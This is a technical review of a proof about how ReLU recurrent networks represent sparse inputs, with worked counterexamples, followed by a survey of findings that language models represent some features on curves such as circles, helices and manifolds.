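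At any step the window contains T inputs, with ages from 0 to T − 1. They form T(T − 1)/2 pairs, and both inputs in a pair are non-zero with probability p². The probability that two or more inputs in the window are non-zero is therefore about

p² T(T − 1)/2

This is never too low, since it counts a window with three non-zero inputs three times, once for each pair. To keep the probability below a tolerance δ, it is enough that

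p < √( 2δ / (T(T − 1)) )

If the spectral radius is 0.5 and we ignore anything below 1% of its original size, then T is 7, because six halvings leave 1.6% and seven leave 0.8%. A window of 7 steps contains 21 pairs of steps. If the tolerated probability is 0.001, then 21p² must be below 0.001, so p must be below about 0.007, or one non-zero input in roughly 145 steps.

Networks with longer memories need rarer inputs. With the same ε and δ, the formula gives:

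| Spectral radius | Memory window T | Largest p | Average steps per non-zero input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.0069 | 145 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 0.0022 | 460 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 0.0010 | 970 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 0.0001 | 10,300 |

In every row, the window contains just under 0.05 non-zero inputs on average, so a network with a memory ten times as long needs inputs about ten times as rare. Making the tolerance for coincidences a hundred times stricter requires inputs only ten times as rare, because the probability of a coincidence depends on p².

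Sharma and colleagues also give a condition without T, that p be below √(2δ) log(1/ρ) / log(1/ε), and present it as the looser of the two. In the example with ρ = 0.5, it is slightly stricter, with a limit of 0.0067 instead of 0.0069. It divides √(2δ) by log ε / log ρ, which is 6.64, while the condition with T divides it by √(7 × 6), which is 6.48. The condition without T therefore works as an approximation, but not as the inequality they state.

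A tolerance of 0.001 is also less strict than it sounds, because the window is usually empty. With T = 7 and p = 0.0069, only about 4.7% of steps have any non-zero input in the window, and about 2% of those have more than one. Still, for any fixed network with ρ below 1 and any positive ε and δ, some p is small enough, and the rest of the proof relies on this.

Sharma tested how well the single-input approximation predicts the loss, using networks with linear recurrence and a ReLU on the output. With only one non-zero input in play, a negative a_s produces no output at all, and the loss is approximately proportional to

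(ReLU(a_k) − 1)² + Σ_{s≠k} ReLU(a_s)²

Sharma generated 500 random two-neuron networks at each of several spectral radii from 0.75 to 1 and measured their loss on the 5-delay task over 100,000 sequences. When 30% of inputs were non-zero, the formula was off by more than 10% at every spectral radius. When fewer than 10% were non-zero, the error was mostly below 5%, and at p = 0.01 the formula was nearly exact except at the highest spectral radii.

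That is better than the bound suggests. At p = 0.01 and a spectral radius of 0.8, the window contains two or more non-zero inputs at about 1.9% of steps, nearly twenty times the tolerance in the table. Evidently, the average loss can stay low despite a fair number of these overlaps. The test is weaker evidence about individual hidden states, and its networks had no ReLU in the recurrence.

### Putting ReLU back

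With ReLU in the recurrence, the network is again

h_t = w_x x_t + W_h ReLU(h_{t−1})

and the third hidden state is

h_3 = w_x x_3 + W_h ReLU( w_x x_2 + W_h ReLU(w_x x_1) )

Here x_1 and x_2 are inside the same ReLU. Since ReLU does not preserve addition, the result generally cannot be split into one part that depends only on x_1 and another that depends only on x_2. Every further step adds another nested ReLU, and Sharma calls the general case intractable.

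Now suppose that only one input is non-zero, with a positive value x. Until it arrives, the hidden state is zero, because the network has no bias and ReLU(0) = 0. When it arrives, the hidden state becomes x w_x. ReLU preserves multiplication by a positive number, so one step later the hidden state is

W_h ReLU(x w_x) = x W_h ReLU(w_x)

The value x is now outside the ReLU, and what remains, W_h ReLU(w_x), depends only on the weights. Call this vector w_1. The following step gives W_h ReLU(x w_1) = x W_h ReLU(w_1), so x comes out again. Repeating this s times gives

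h_t = w_s x_{t−s}, with w_0 = w_x and w_{s+1} = W_h ReLU(w_s)

w_s has no compact formula like the linear network's W_h^s w_x, but anyone with the weights can compute it in s steps. If the network receives several features at each step, the same calculation gives one direction for each combination of feature and age, as long as only one feature value is non-zero in the whole window.

The earlier weights, w_x = (1, 1) and a quarter turn with shortening by a fifth, show what ReLU changes:

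| Age of the input | Without ReLU, input 1 | With ReLU, input 1 | With ReLU, input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| 1 | (−0.8, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.8) | (−1.6, 1.6) |
| 2 | (−0.64, −0.64) | (−0.64, 0) | (−1.28, 0) |
| 3 | (0.512, −0.512) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The two networks agree up to age 1 because ReLU has had no negative entries to remove. ReLU then changes (−0.8, 0.8) to (0, 0.8), which W_h maps to (−0.64, 0). At the next step ReLU replaces the −0.64 with 0, leaving the zero vector. The direction at age 2 therefore differs from the linear network's, but it is the same for both inputs, and the input of 2 produces twice the other input's vector at every age.

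ReLU also shortens the memory. The linear network takes 21 steps to reduce an input to below 1% of its original size, whereas the ReLU network loses it completely after three. If non-zero inputs are at least three steps apart, the ReLU network's hidden state is always exactly one fixed direction times one value.

### What the derivation needs from ReLU

The derivation uses only one property of ReLU, positive homogeneity, which means that f(ax) = a f(x) for every a ≥ 0. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) proves that a function of one number has this property exactly when its graph is a straight line from the origin on each side of zero, possibly with different slopes. In JAX, a machine learning library, the only activation functions with this property are ReLU, the identity, and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers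 by a small constant instead of setting them to zero.

Tanh, the traditional choice for recurrent networks, does not qualify because it levels off near 1. If a neuron pair receives (1, 2), tanh gives about (0.76, 0.96). Doubling the input to (2, 4) gives about (0.96, 1.00), a longer vector that points in a different direction. In a tanh network, then, a feature's representation can follow a curve as the feature gets stronger, even when no other feature is present.

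*A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) proves that a ReLU network without biases is positively homogeneous, however many layers it has, because composing positively homogeneous functions gives another one. A recurrent network that receives one input and then s zeros does the same computation as a feed-forward network of this kind with s hidden layers. The paper treats positive homogeneity as a severe handicap. When the input is a single number between 0 and 1, a ReLU network without biases can compute only linear functions of it, so training has to change the biases for almost any interesting task.

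This network represents a single non-negative input as a direction because it cannot represent one in any other way. The single-input result therefore gives no reason for a network to prefer directions over other representations. It holds for every choice of weights, trained or random, unlike the theorems that derive directions from next-word training.

Sharma says the result also relies on defining the hidden state as the numbers before ReLU. That seems unnecessary, since ReLU(x w_s) = x ReLU(w_s), which is still a fixed vector times x. The definition does affect what information is available to an observer or the output weights. In the example, the input at age 2 is (−0.64, 0) before ReLU and (0, 0) after it.

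### From one input to a long sequence

Even when non-zero inputs are rare, a long sequence contains many of them, so the single-input calculation applies only if the effects of old inputs fade. The spectral-radius argument established this only for linear recurrence. For ReLU recurrence, Sharma and colleagues argue that fading is plausible but do not prove it. They point out that echo state networks, which are nonlinear and in which the effects of old inputs fade by definition, do well on many sequence tasks. They also note that a spectral radius above 1 is known to make training unstable.

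The proof is easy when W_h shortens every vector to at most r times its length, with r below 1. ReLU never moves two hidden states further apart, so the effect of changing an old input shrinks to at most r times its size at each step, whatever the later inputs are. The memory window is at most log ε / log r, rounded up. In the example r is 0.8, so the window is at most 21 steps for any sequence of inputs.

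The result is the scaling property: the hidden state represents an input of a given age along one fixed direction, with a length proportional to the input. The result does not involve addition, because only one input is present. The theorem applies to a network h_t = w_x x_t + W_h ReLU(h_{t−1}) that starts from zero and receives independent non-negative inputs, each non-zero with probability p. It assumes that the weights make the effect of inputs at least T steps old negligible, whatever follows them. Then, at any given step, the hidden state equals the value of a single input x_{t−s} times a vector w_s, up to that negligible effect, where w_s depends only on the weights and the age s. The probability that this fails is at most p² T(T − 1)/2, which goes to zero as p does.

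## What the proof assumes and where it fails

Some of the theorem's assumptions can be dropped with little effect, while dropping others changes the conclusion. Neither the thesis nor the conference paper works through cases where the theorem fails, so the numerical examples below are new. Most reuse the earlier weights, with w_x = (1, 1) and a W_h that rotates a vector 90 degrees anticlockwise and shortens it by a fifth.

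Two published responses to the paper concentrate on its other results. Shi and colleagues restate its loss formulas and list what those formulas do not establish. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave AI agents the paper's research question without the paper or web access. The agents reproduced an average of 4.2 of its ten main findings. They did better on linear networks than on ReLU networks, and they rarely discovered how ReLU networks drop old inputs abruptly. This study tests the agents more than the paper and does not examine the proof.

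### Two inputs at once

Suppose the input is 1 at two successive steps and 0 afterwards. At the second step, the hidden state is (1, 1) + (−0.8, 0.8) = (0.2, 1.8). Both entries are positive, so ReLU changes nothing, and one step later the state is (−1.44, 0.16). At that step, the first input alone would have produced (−0.64, 0), and the second input alone would have produced (−0.8, 0.8). These sum to (−1.44, 0.80), which differs from the actual state in the second entry, so the addition property fails.

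The difference arises in the first neuron. When the older input is alone, it contributes −0.8 there, which ReLU replaces with zero. When a new input adds 1 before ReLU is applied, the sum is 0.2, which ReLU leaves unchanged.

After one more step, the older input should have no effect at all, and the newer one should leave (−0.64, 0). The actual state is (−0.128, 0), which is what a single input of 0.2 would leave. If the newer input is b instead of 1, the state at this point is

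(−0.64 ReLU(b − 0.8), 0)

The network therefore loses any newer input of 0.8 or less, and doubling the newer input from 1 to 2 makes the vector six times as long. When inputs overlap, addition can fail, and so can scaling of each individual input.

A weaker form of scaling still holds, in which doubling every input in the sequence doubles the hidden state, however many inputs there are. This is because positive homogeneity applies to the sequence as a whole. Addition can also hold, since ReLU(a + b) equals ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) whenever a and b do not have opposite signs. A network whose weights are all non-negative therefore behaves like a linear network on non-negative inputs, so scaling and addition both hold even when every input is non-zero.

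This failure, in which a ReLU network produces the wrong sum, is different from what Sharma calls composition interference. In composition interference, two vectors add up correctly, but their sum resembles the vector of a third input. This also occurs in linear networks, where it causes wrong readings without violating the hypothesis.

### Negative inputs

Sharma restricts inputs to non-negative values when the output has a ReLU, because such a network could not reproduce a negative input. The derivation also depends on this restriction, since a factor can be moved outside the ReLU only if it is non-negative.

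A negative input follows the path that starts from −w_x, which can be quite different from the path for a positive input. With w_x = (1, 1), an input of −1 produces (−1, −1). ReLU turns this into zero, so no information about the input remains one step later. An input of 1 still has an effect after two steps.

If w_x is (1, −1) instead, the state represents inputs of both signs one step later, but in perpendicular directions. It is (0, 0.8) after an input of 1 and (−0.8, 0) after an input of −1, whereas a single feature direction would make these vectors opposite. Each sign has its own ray, along which the state scales with the size of the input.

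In this case a linear probe can still recover the signed value, because the dot product with (1.25, 1.25) gives 1 for the first state and −1 for the second. But if the two columns of W_h are equal, both signs produce the same vector, which encodes the input's magnitude but not its sign.

If a feature can be positive or negative, we can count its positive and negative parts as two non-negative features. The theorem then applies to both, but they need two directions instead of one.

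### Biases, tanh and gates

Most networks have biases, and a bias breaks positive homogeneity even if the network only ever receives one input. Add a bias of (0, −1) at every step of the example. Before any input arrives, the hidden state rests at (0, −1). One step after an input, its difference from the resting state is:

| Input | Change in the hidden state | Change if scaling held |
|---|---|---|
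| 1 | (0, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| 2 | (−0.8, 1.6) | (0, 1.6) |
| 4 | (−2.4, 3.2) | (0, 3.2) |

The direction stays the same up to an input of 1, then turns because the second neuron becomes positive. Making inputs rarer does not help, since the bias is present at every step. Scaling still holds exactly for inputs too small to change the sign of any neuron, and approximately for inputs so large that the bias hardly matters, but the direction differs between the two ranges. A bias on the output alone, which Sharma also studies, is harmless because it does not affect the hidden state.

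With tanh, how badly scaling fails depends on the size of the activations. Doubling (1, 2) turns the output vector by nearly six degrees, but doubling (0.1, 0.2) turns it by less than one, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero. A tanh network whose activations all stay near zero is almost linear, so it nearly satisfies both scaling and addition for a reason unrelated to sparsity.

Gated networks multiply each neuron's update by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the input, the hidden state or both. Suppose an input x would add x to each of two neurons, and their gates are σ(x) and σ(−x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). An input of 1 then adds (0.73, 0.27), while an input of 2 adds (1.76, 0.24), so doubling the input makes the second entry smaller. If the rest of the recurrence is linear and the gates depend only on the current input, this distortion happens only when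 the input enters. Afterwards the inputs are zero, so the gates are constant and the hidden state changes linearly. Gates that depend on the hidden state can distort it at every step.

The result also holds for leaky ReLU. With a slope of 0.1 for negative values, the example's direction at age 2 changes from (−0.64, 0) to (−0.64, −0.064), and an input of 2 still gives exactly twice that. However, the network no longer loses an input completely after three steps. Sharma and colleagues say that extending their work to other activation functions is not trivial. That is fair for their results on trained networks, but the single-input derivation is easy to extend.

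### Before or after ReLU

We saw in the derivation that when only one input is active, the values scale with it both before and after ReLU. But defining the hidden state as the values before ReLU has other advantages.

The newest input always satisfies both scaling and addition, because the hidden state is w_x x_t plus a vector that depends only on earlier inputs. The newest input therefore contributes exactly w_x x_t, however many other inputs are present. The corner in the earlier example, (x, x − 1), appears only after ReLU.

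The definition also leaves more room for directions, because output weights applied to the values before ReLU can use the whole space. After ReLU no entry is negative, so no two directions can be more than 90 degrees apart. This rules out opposite pairs and the pentagon of five features.

Sharma and colleagues say they chose this form of the network because it is standard in computational neuroscience and is the most direct extension of Elhage and colleagues' model to recurrence.

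### A spectral radius below 1 is not enough

For ReLU recurrence, Sharma argued only by analogy that old inputs fade when the spectral radius is below 1. Two neurons are enough to show that the analogy can fail. Let W_h have the rows (1.5, 2) and (−1.5, −1.5). Its eigenvalues are about 0.87i and −0.87i, so its spectral radius is 0.87. Starting from (1, 0), with no further input, the hidden states are:

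| Step | Linear recurrence | ReLU recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (1.5, −1.5) | (1.5, −1.5) |
| 2 | (−0.75, 0) | (2.25, −2.25) |
| 3 | (−1.13, 1.13) | (3.38, −3.38) |
| 20 | (0.06, 0) | (3,325, −3,325) |

In the linear network, the second neuron's value of −1.5 reduces the first neuron's activation. ReLU sets that value to zero, which leaves the first neuron with only its own feedback, at a weight of 1.5. The eigenvalues of the whole matrix are therefore a poor guide to the network's behavior when some neurons are inactive.

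Small changes to these weights do not stop the growth, so Sharma could not dismiss this case as an exception of measure zero. Making inputs rarer does not help either, because every input stays in the hidden state and keeps growing. The vector for a lone input still scales with its value, however long ago it arrived, but after a long sequence the hidden state always contains more than one input.

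*Re-Visiting the Echo State Property*, by Yildiz, Jaeger and Kiebel, had already used analytical examples to show that a spectral radius below 1 does not guarantee that a network forgets its starting state.

The condition is not necessary either. A single ReLU neuron with a recurrent weight of −2 has a spectral radius of 2, yet a single input of 1 produces the states 1, −2 and 0, after which the state stays at 0.

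Sharma's proof that a finite long-run loss requires forgetting assumed both linear recurrence and a linear output, but Sharma and colleagues also rely on it for networks with a ReLU output, where the result can fail. One counterexample is a single neuron with linear recurrence, an input weight of 1, a recurrent weight of 2 and an output weight of −1. Non-negative inputs make its state grow without limit, but the output before the ReLU is never positive, so the network always outputs zero. Its loss therefore stays finite, and the same is true for all nearby weights.

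Such a network is useless for the task, but a finite loss is too weak an assumption to prove that ReLU networks have to forget. A proof would have to assume that they perform well.

The problem is less serious in large random networks. *Nonlinear system modeling with random matrices* shows that the update from one state to the next shrinks differences with high probability, even when only the spectral-radius condition holds. *Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity* (2025) states that the usual practice of setting the spectral radius below 1 rarely fails, although the practice lacks a general proof. These results make Sharma's analogy reasonable for networks with random recurrent weights. They support it less for trained networks, because training can produce matrices as structured as the counterexample.

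### Two ways to guarantee forgetting

The stronger condition from the derivation guarantees that old inputs fade, whatever follows them. It requires the largest singular value of W_h, r, to be below 1, so that W_h shortens every vector to at most r times its length. *Echo State Condition at the Critical Point* (Mayer, 2014) gives the same condition for any activation function that never increases the difference between two numbers.

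*Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity* points out that a proof for ReLU must also show that the hidden state stays bounded, since ReLU has no upper limit. The state is bounded if the inputs have a maximum value x_max, because its length is then at most x_max ‖w_x‖ / (1 − r), where ‖w_x‖ is the length of w_x. In the example, r is 0.8 and inputs of up to 1 keep the length below about 7.1. *Echo state networks are universal* (2018) derives a similar guarantee from the same inequality, but its theorem doesn't cover ReLU because it requires a differentiable squashing function.

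The memory window has to be longer than Sharma's formula gives, because small traces of many old inputs can add up. The traces of all inputs at least T steps old total at most r^T / (1 − r) times the effect of a new input of maximum size. To keep this below 1% when r is 0.8, T must be 28 instead of 21. With a tolerance of 0.001 for coincidences, the largest permitted p then falls from 0.0022 to 0.0016, or one non-zero input in about 615 steps.

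This condition on r is restrictive. *Local homeostatic regulation of the spectral radius of echo-state networks* (2021) notes that the largest singular value of a large random matrix is about twice its spectral radius, so the spectral radius would have to be below about 0.5. The condition also excludes the perfect solution to the k-delay task, whose matrix moves each value along a row of neurons without shrinking it. For this matrix r is 1, although the network forgets every input after k + 1 steps.

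Mayer shows that at r = 1 the outcome depends on the activation function. A single ReLU neuron with a recurrent weight of 1 keeps a positive input forever, whereas the same neuron with tanh reduces an input of 1 to 0.76, then 0.64, then 0.57, and so on.

For the row of neurons, if we measure each neuron's activation in units twice as large as the previous neuron's, each step along the row halves the measured value, and r becomes 0.5. ReLU works the same way in any positive units, so the proof applies whenever some choice of units brings r below 1. No choice does this for the counterexample, because its first neuron feeds itself with a weight of 1.5 in any units.

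ReLU networks can also forget by resetting. With the example's weights, three steps without input set any hidden state to zero, even one in which several inputs overlapped. If a network resets after T empty steps, and a window of 2T steps contains only one non-zero input, then the hidden state at the end of the window is exactly x w_s. If the input is at least T steps old, the network has reset since it arrived. Otherwise, at least T empty steps came before it, so the network was at zero when it arrived.

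The example has T = 3, so the window has six steps and 15 pairs. The same tolerance of 0.001 allows p up to about 0.008, or one non-zero input in 122 steps, compared with one in 615 under the condition on r. Sharma calls this behaviour sharp forgetting and argues that ReLU makes it easier for a network to have a limited memory. Sharp forgetting is a more natural basis for the proof than the spectral radius, but a network that sharply forgets each lone input might still not reset from every state.

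### Inputs that come in bursts

The proof uses independence only to estimate how often inputs coincide. The scaling property holds for a lone input regardless of the process that produced it. But the estimate can be far off when inputs cluster.

With a window of 21 steps and p = 0.0022, independent inputs put two or more non-zero inputs in the same window at about 0.1% of steps. If non-zero inputs instead always come in adjacent pairs, with each step still non-zero 0.22% of the time, a pair lies wholly inside the window at about 2.2% of steps. About 91% of the windows that contain any non-zero input then contain two. Making the pairs rarer lowers the 2.2% but not the 91%, so the single-input formula would still nearly always be wrong for windows that contain a non-zero input.

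The general bound replaces one factor of p with a conditional probability. Let c_j be the chance that the input j steps after a non-zero one is also non-zero. The probability of a coincidence in the window is then at most

p [ (T − 1) c_1 + (T − 2) c_2 + … + c_(T−1) ]

If inputs are independent, every c_j equals p and the bound becomes p² T(T − 1)/2, as before. Inputs can be much more frequent if they are spaced apart. For example, if one arrives exactly every 21 steps, no two ever share the window, even though p is about 0.048, more than 20 times the limit for independent inputs.

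Sharma calls independence a strong assumption that is unlikely to hold in practice, and suggests next studying inputs from a Markov chain, in which each input depends on the one before. Shi and colleagues say that correlated inputs would add terms to the loss formula.

### Several features at once

Sharma and colleagues extend the linear network's loss formula to inputs with several features, but their derivation for ReLU recurrence assumes that each input is a single number. With d features and a window of T steps, it still works if at most one of the dT values is non-zero, so p now has to be below

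√( 2δ / (dT(dT − 1)) )

For 1,000 features, a window of 21 steps and the same tolerance, each feature can be non-zero only about once every 470,000 steps. Across all the features, that is still about one non-zero value every 470 steps. Adding features therefore doesn't increase the total activity the network can process, so each feature has to be active less often.

The effects of two features at the same step can fail to add, just as those of two inputs at different steps can. Suppose one feature enters as (1, −0.5) and the other as (−0.5, 1). One step later, the first alone would give (0, 0.8) and the second alone (−0.8, 0), which add up to (−0.8, 0.8). Together they enter as (0.5, 0.5) and give (−0.4, 0.4), which is half that sum.

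The theorem does cover a fixed bundle of features. If an input always activates the same features in the same proportions, the whole bundle has a direction at each age and scales along it. In a network that reads text, one could apply this to the vector for an isolated word. This would give a direction for the word, but it would not show that the word's separate properties, such as being French or being a verb, have directions that add up to it.

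### Reading an input of unknown age

The theorem treats the same input as a different feature at each age. The example's three vectors, (1, 1), (−0.8, 0.8) and (−0.64, 0), therefore include a direction for "the input one step ago" but none for "a recent input, whenever it arrived".

The linear probe (−0.125, 1.125) correctly gives 1 for an input of 1 when it is new and when it is one step old, but gives 0.08 at age 2. The first two values determine the probe, so no linear probe is correct at all three ages. A linear probe also cannot pick out age 1 alone, because it would have to give zero for both (1, 1) and (−0.64, 0), the vectors for ages 0 and 2, and in two dimensions only the zero vector does that. So even when inputs never overlap, the theorem does not guarantee that a linear probe can read them exactly.

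With more neurons, the network could give each age an independent direction, and a probe could then read one age or all of them. A network can also use the same direction for every age, as a single neuron with a recurrent weight of 0.8 does. Its state then doesn't separate age from strength, because an input of 1 from one step ago leaves the same state as a new input of 0.8.

If the feature is defined as the input itself, regardless of its age, then the example stores one feature along three different directions. This description fits the hidden states as well as Sharma's does. Under either description, to probe or steer such a network, researchers need to know how long ago the input arrived.

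## The case that some features are not single directions

Linear probes and steering vectors work with directions, so researchers who use them will mostly find features that have directions. Smith's 2024 argument against the strong version of the hypothesis starts from this bias. Smith accepted that the directions researchers had found were real, but argued that nobody had shown they were typical of everything a network uses. An autoencoder's directions may also differ from the network's own. If a model stores three colours and three shapes as six directions, a large autoencoder could instead learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape.

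Smith's deeper objection is that a network may act on knowledge that it doesn't store as a feature anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations. If it chooses a move because a search 200 moves deep gave a better expected result, the reason may not be stored in any single part of the program. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search like this in a language model's weights, so the example shows only that tacit representation is possible. Smith has since written that the essay's title, which includes the words "could be wrong", should have been more confident.

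### Features that do not split into lines

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) reported counterexamples in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They distinguish two claims within the hypothesis, that every feature lies along a line and that activation vectors are sparse sums of features, and dispute only the first.

A feature that takes up two dimensions might just be two ordinary features side by side, so Engels and colleagues needed a definition that excludes such cases. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet one of two conditions:

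- a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- The feature is a mixture, in which b is zero for some share of the inputs and those inputs need only a. Their example is dog breeds with a separate axis for each breed.

A feature whose values are spread evenly around the unit circle meets neither condition. Its two coordinates are not independent, because when the first is 1, the second must be 0, and when the first is 0, the second must be 1 or −1. Rotating the circle leaves the distribution of values unchanged, and no straight line contains more than two points of the circle.

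Taken literally, the definition would still make the days of the week reducible, because a line through any two of seven separate points contains two sevenths of them. In practice, Engels and colleagues use two graded scores. The first is the smallest amount of information that a and b share under any rotation, which is zero if some rotation makes them independent. The second is the largest fraction of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. The days of the week scored 0.95 bits and 47.5%. The 47.5% is not especially low, but typical clusters looked more reducible on both scores.

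Engels and colleagues searched for features that are not single directions by clustering the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. An autoencoder could describe a circle with two directions, but both would be active for most inputs, which the training penalty discourages. It therefore tends to learn many directions spread around the circle, and neighbouring ones have a high cosine similarity. Engels and colleagues grouped similar directions into clusters, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and examined the resulting shapes.

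In GPT-2, researchers found the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, days ranked 9th by combined score, years 15th and months 28th. The researchers had already picked out these three by eye. They could not tell whether the other high-scoring clusters were features they had failed to interpret or whether few such features exist.

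### Arithmetic on a circle

A circle is convenient for calendar arithmetic. Moving forward four days is a turn of four sevenths, which takes Saturday to Wednesday without any special rule for passing Sunday. Engels and colleagues tested whether models use this with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and similar questions about months:

| Model | Days correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
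|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the task. The two larger models did no better than chance on the same arithmetic written in symbols, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

For the larger models, the researchers trained a linear probe to map the activations at the word "Monday" to Monday's point on a circle. They then moved that point to another day's position, such as Friday's, and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with the one from a Friday prompt. This intervention usually worked better than replacing the five directions of greatest variation. Since the average vector contains nothing about the particular day, the circle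 must be enough for the model to compute the answer. The experiment doesn't show whether the model also stores the day elsewhere.

Interventions also worked in the plane from the autoencoder clusters, which suggests that the circle did not come from training the probe to find one. At layer 8 of Mistral, interventions in that plane changed the difference between the two answers' scores to −2.01 on average, compared with −2.58 for the trained probe. At layer 6, the autoencoder's plane gave −2.32, while the layer-8 probe had almost no effect.

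As one would expect, Mistral's activations for "very early" on a given day lie towards the previous day, and those for "very late" lie towards the next one.

### Numbers on a spiral

Ordinary addition has no natural circle, since 99 + 1 is not 0. Even so, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found circles in the way that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation vector for a number a as

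h_a = C B(a)

where C is a fitted matrix and B(a) lists a itself together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single T this would be a helix, a circle that climbs as the number grows. With four, it is a helix that turns at four speeds at once.

The circle for T = 2 is only a single direction, because its sine is zero for every whole number. That direction separates even numbers from odd ones. The other three circles need two dimensions each.

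Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by turning dials. For 27 + 38, the dial with period 10 starts at 7 and turns by 8, ending at 5. The dial with period 100 turns from 27 to 65. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers read the answer from it.

They tested the fit by running GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number and replacing the activation vector at that number with the fitted vector for the right number. The table shows how much this raised the score of the right answer at the best layer. The "nine directions" are those of greatest variation, and the polynomial uses the powers of a from a to a⁹.

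| Problem | Actual vector | Helix | Circles without the line | Nine directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix comes close to the actual vector in its effect, nearly all of which comes from the circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. For multiplication and division, the nine directions do better than the helix, which suggests that the models use some further structure there. The helix also reveals little about how the neurons compute the answer. According to *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), neurons that apply many separate rules of thumb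 could produce the same geometry.

### A curve for counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a curved representation. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface. The paper examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens without a visual layout, so it has to keep count of the characters in the current line, work out the usual width from earlier lines and check whether the next word fits.

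The average activations for each character count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variation takes six dimensions. Yet a linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, which would normally be taken as evidence for a single direction. A helix shows how both can be true, because the height along its axis can give the count exactly even though the points are nowhere near a straight line. A successful probe therefore doesn't show whether the activations lie along a line or along a curve that advances steadily in one direction.

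The model also uses these six dimensions to predict line breaks. Removing them hurt its predictions noticeably only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the true count's average vector with another count's, in those six dimensions alone, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons against representing counts along a single direction. If 150 counts were equally spaced along a ray from the origin, the last vector would have to be 150 times as long as the first. Transformers also repeatedly rescale their activation vectors, which removes differences in length. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart with vectors of similar length.

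The other reason concerns comparison. Attention heads compare vectors through dot products. If the count i and the line width k were each stored along one direction, the dot product would be a multiple of i × k, which keeps growing and has no peak where i comes close to k. Now put both on a circle, at angles θ_i and θ_k, and rotate one of them by a fixed angle φ. The dot product becomes

cos(θ_i − θ_k + φ)

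which is largest when the count falls short of the width by a set amount. The model does something similar on its more complicated curve. Before the rotation, the vectors for matching counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Inside one of the heads that detect the end of a line, it rises to nearly 1 for counts slightly below the width. Several heads use different offsets, and together they estimate how many characters remain.

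### Why features might form curves

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give a more general reason for a layer to represent a feature along a curve. If the layer stores the feature's value z along a straight line, a weighted sum of its activations can only give a linear function of z. If it stores (z, z²), the next layer can compute z − z², which peaks at z = 0.5, in one step. Curving the representation into more dimensions lets a weighted sum compute more functions of z.

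They describe an activation vector as

Σ ρ_f v_f

where ρ_f, never negative, is how strongly the feature f is present, and v_f is a vector of length 1 that depends on the feature's value. If v_f never changes, this is the ordinary hypothesis. If it varies continuously with the value, and different values have different vectors, the vectors form a shape with the same connections as the feature itself: a loop for dates, a curve with two ends for years.

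With one more assumption, lengths along the curve are also proportional to distances in the feature. Suppose that the cosine similarity between the vectors for two nearby values a distance d apart is about 1 − κd², for some positive constant κ. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, so here it is about 2κd². The constant of proportionality is therefore √(2κ).

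Modell and colleagues tested this on years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The years were in almost perfect order along the curve, but the later ones were too far apart. Measuring time as log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, gave a correlation of 0.99 between distance along the curve and distance in time. They chose that scale after seeing that the plain one failed, so the result is weaker support than if they had chosen it in advance. For dates in an OpenAI text embedding model, ordinary circular distance gave a correlation of 0.97. Colours formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, but the distances matched less closely.

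In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found curved arrangements for age, temperature, days and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved activations step by step from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's word probabilities changed smoothly. They also found that sparse autoencoders typically break a curve into overlapping pieces, with each direction covering some of the values. This may partly explain why autoencoders trained twice on the same model learn different directions, and why steering with a single direction often works badly.

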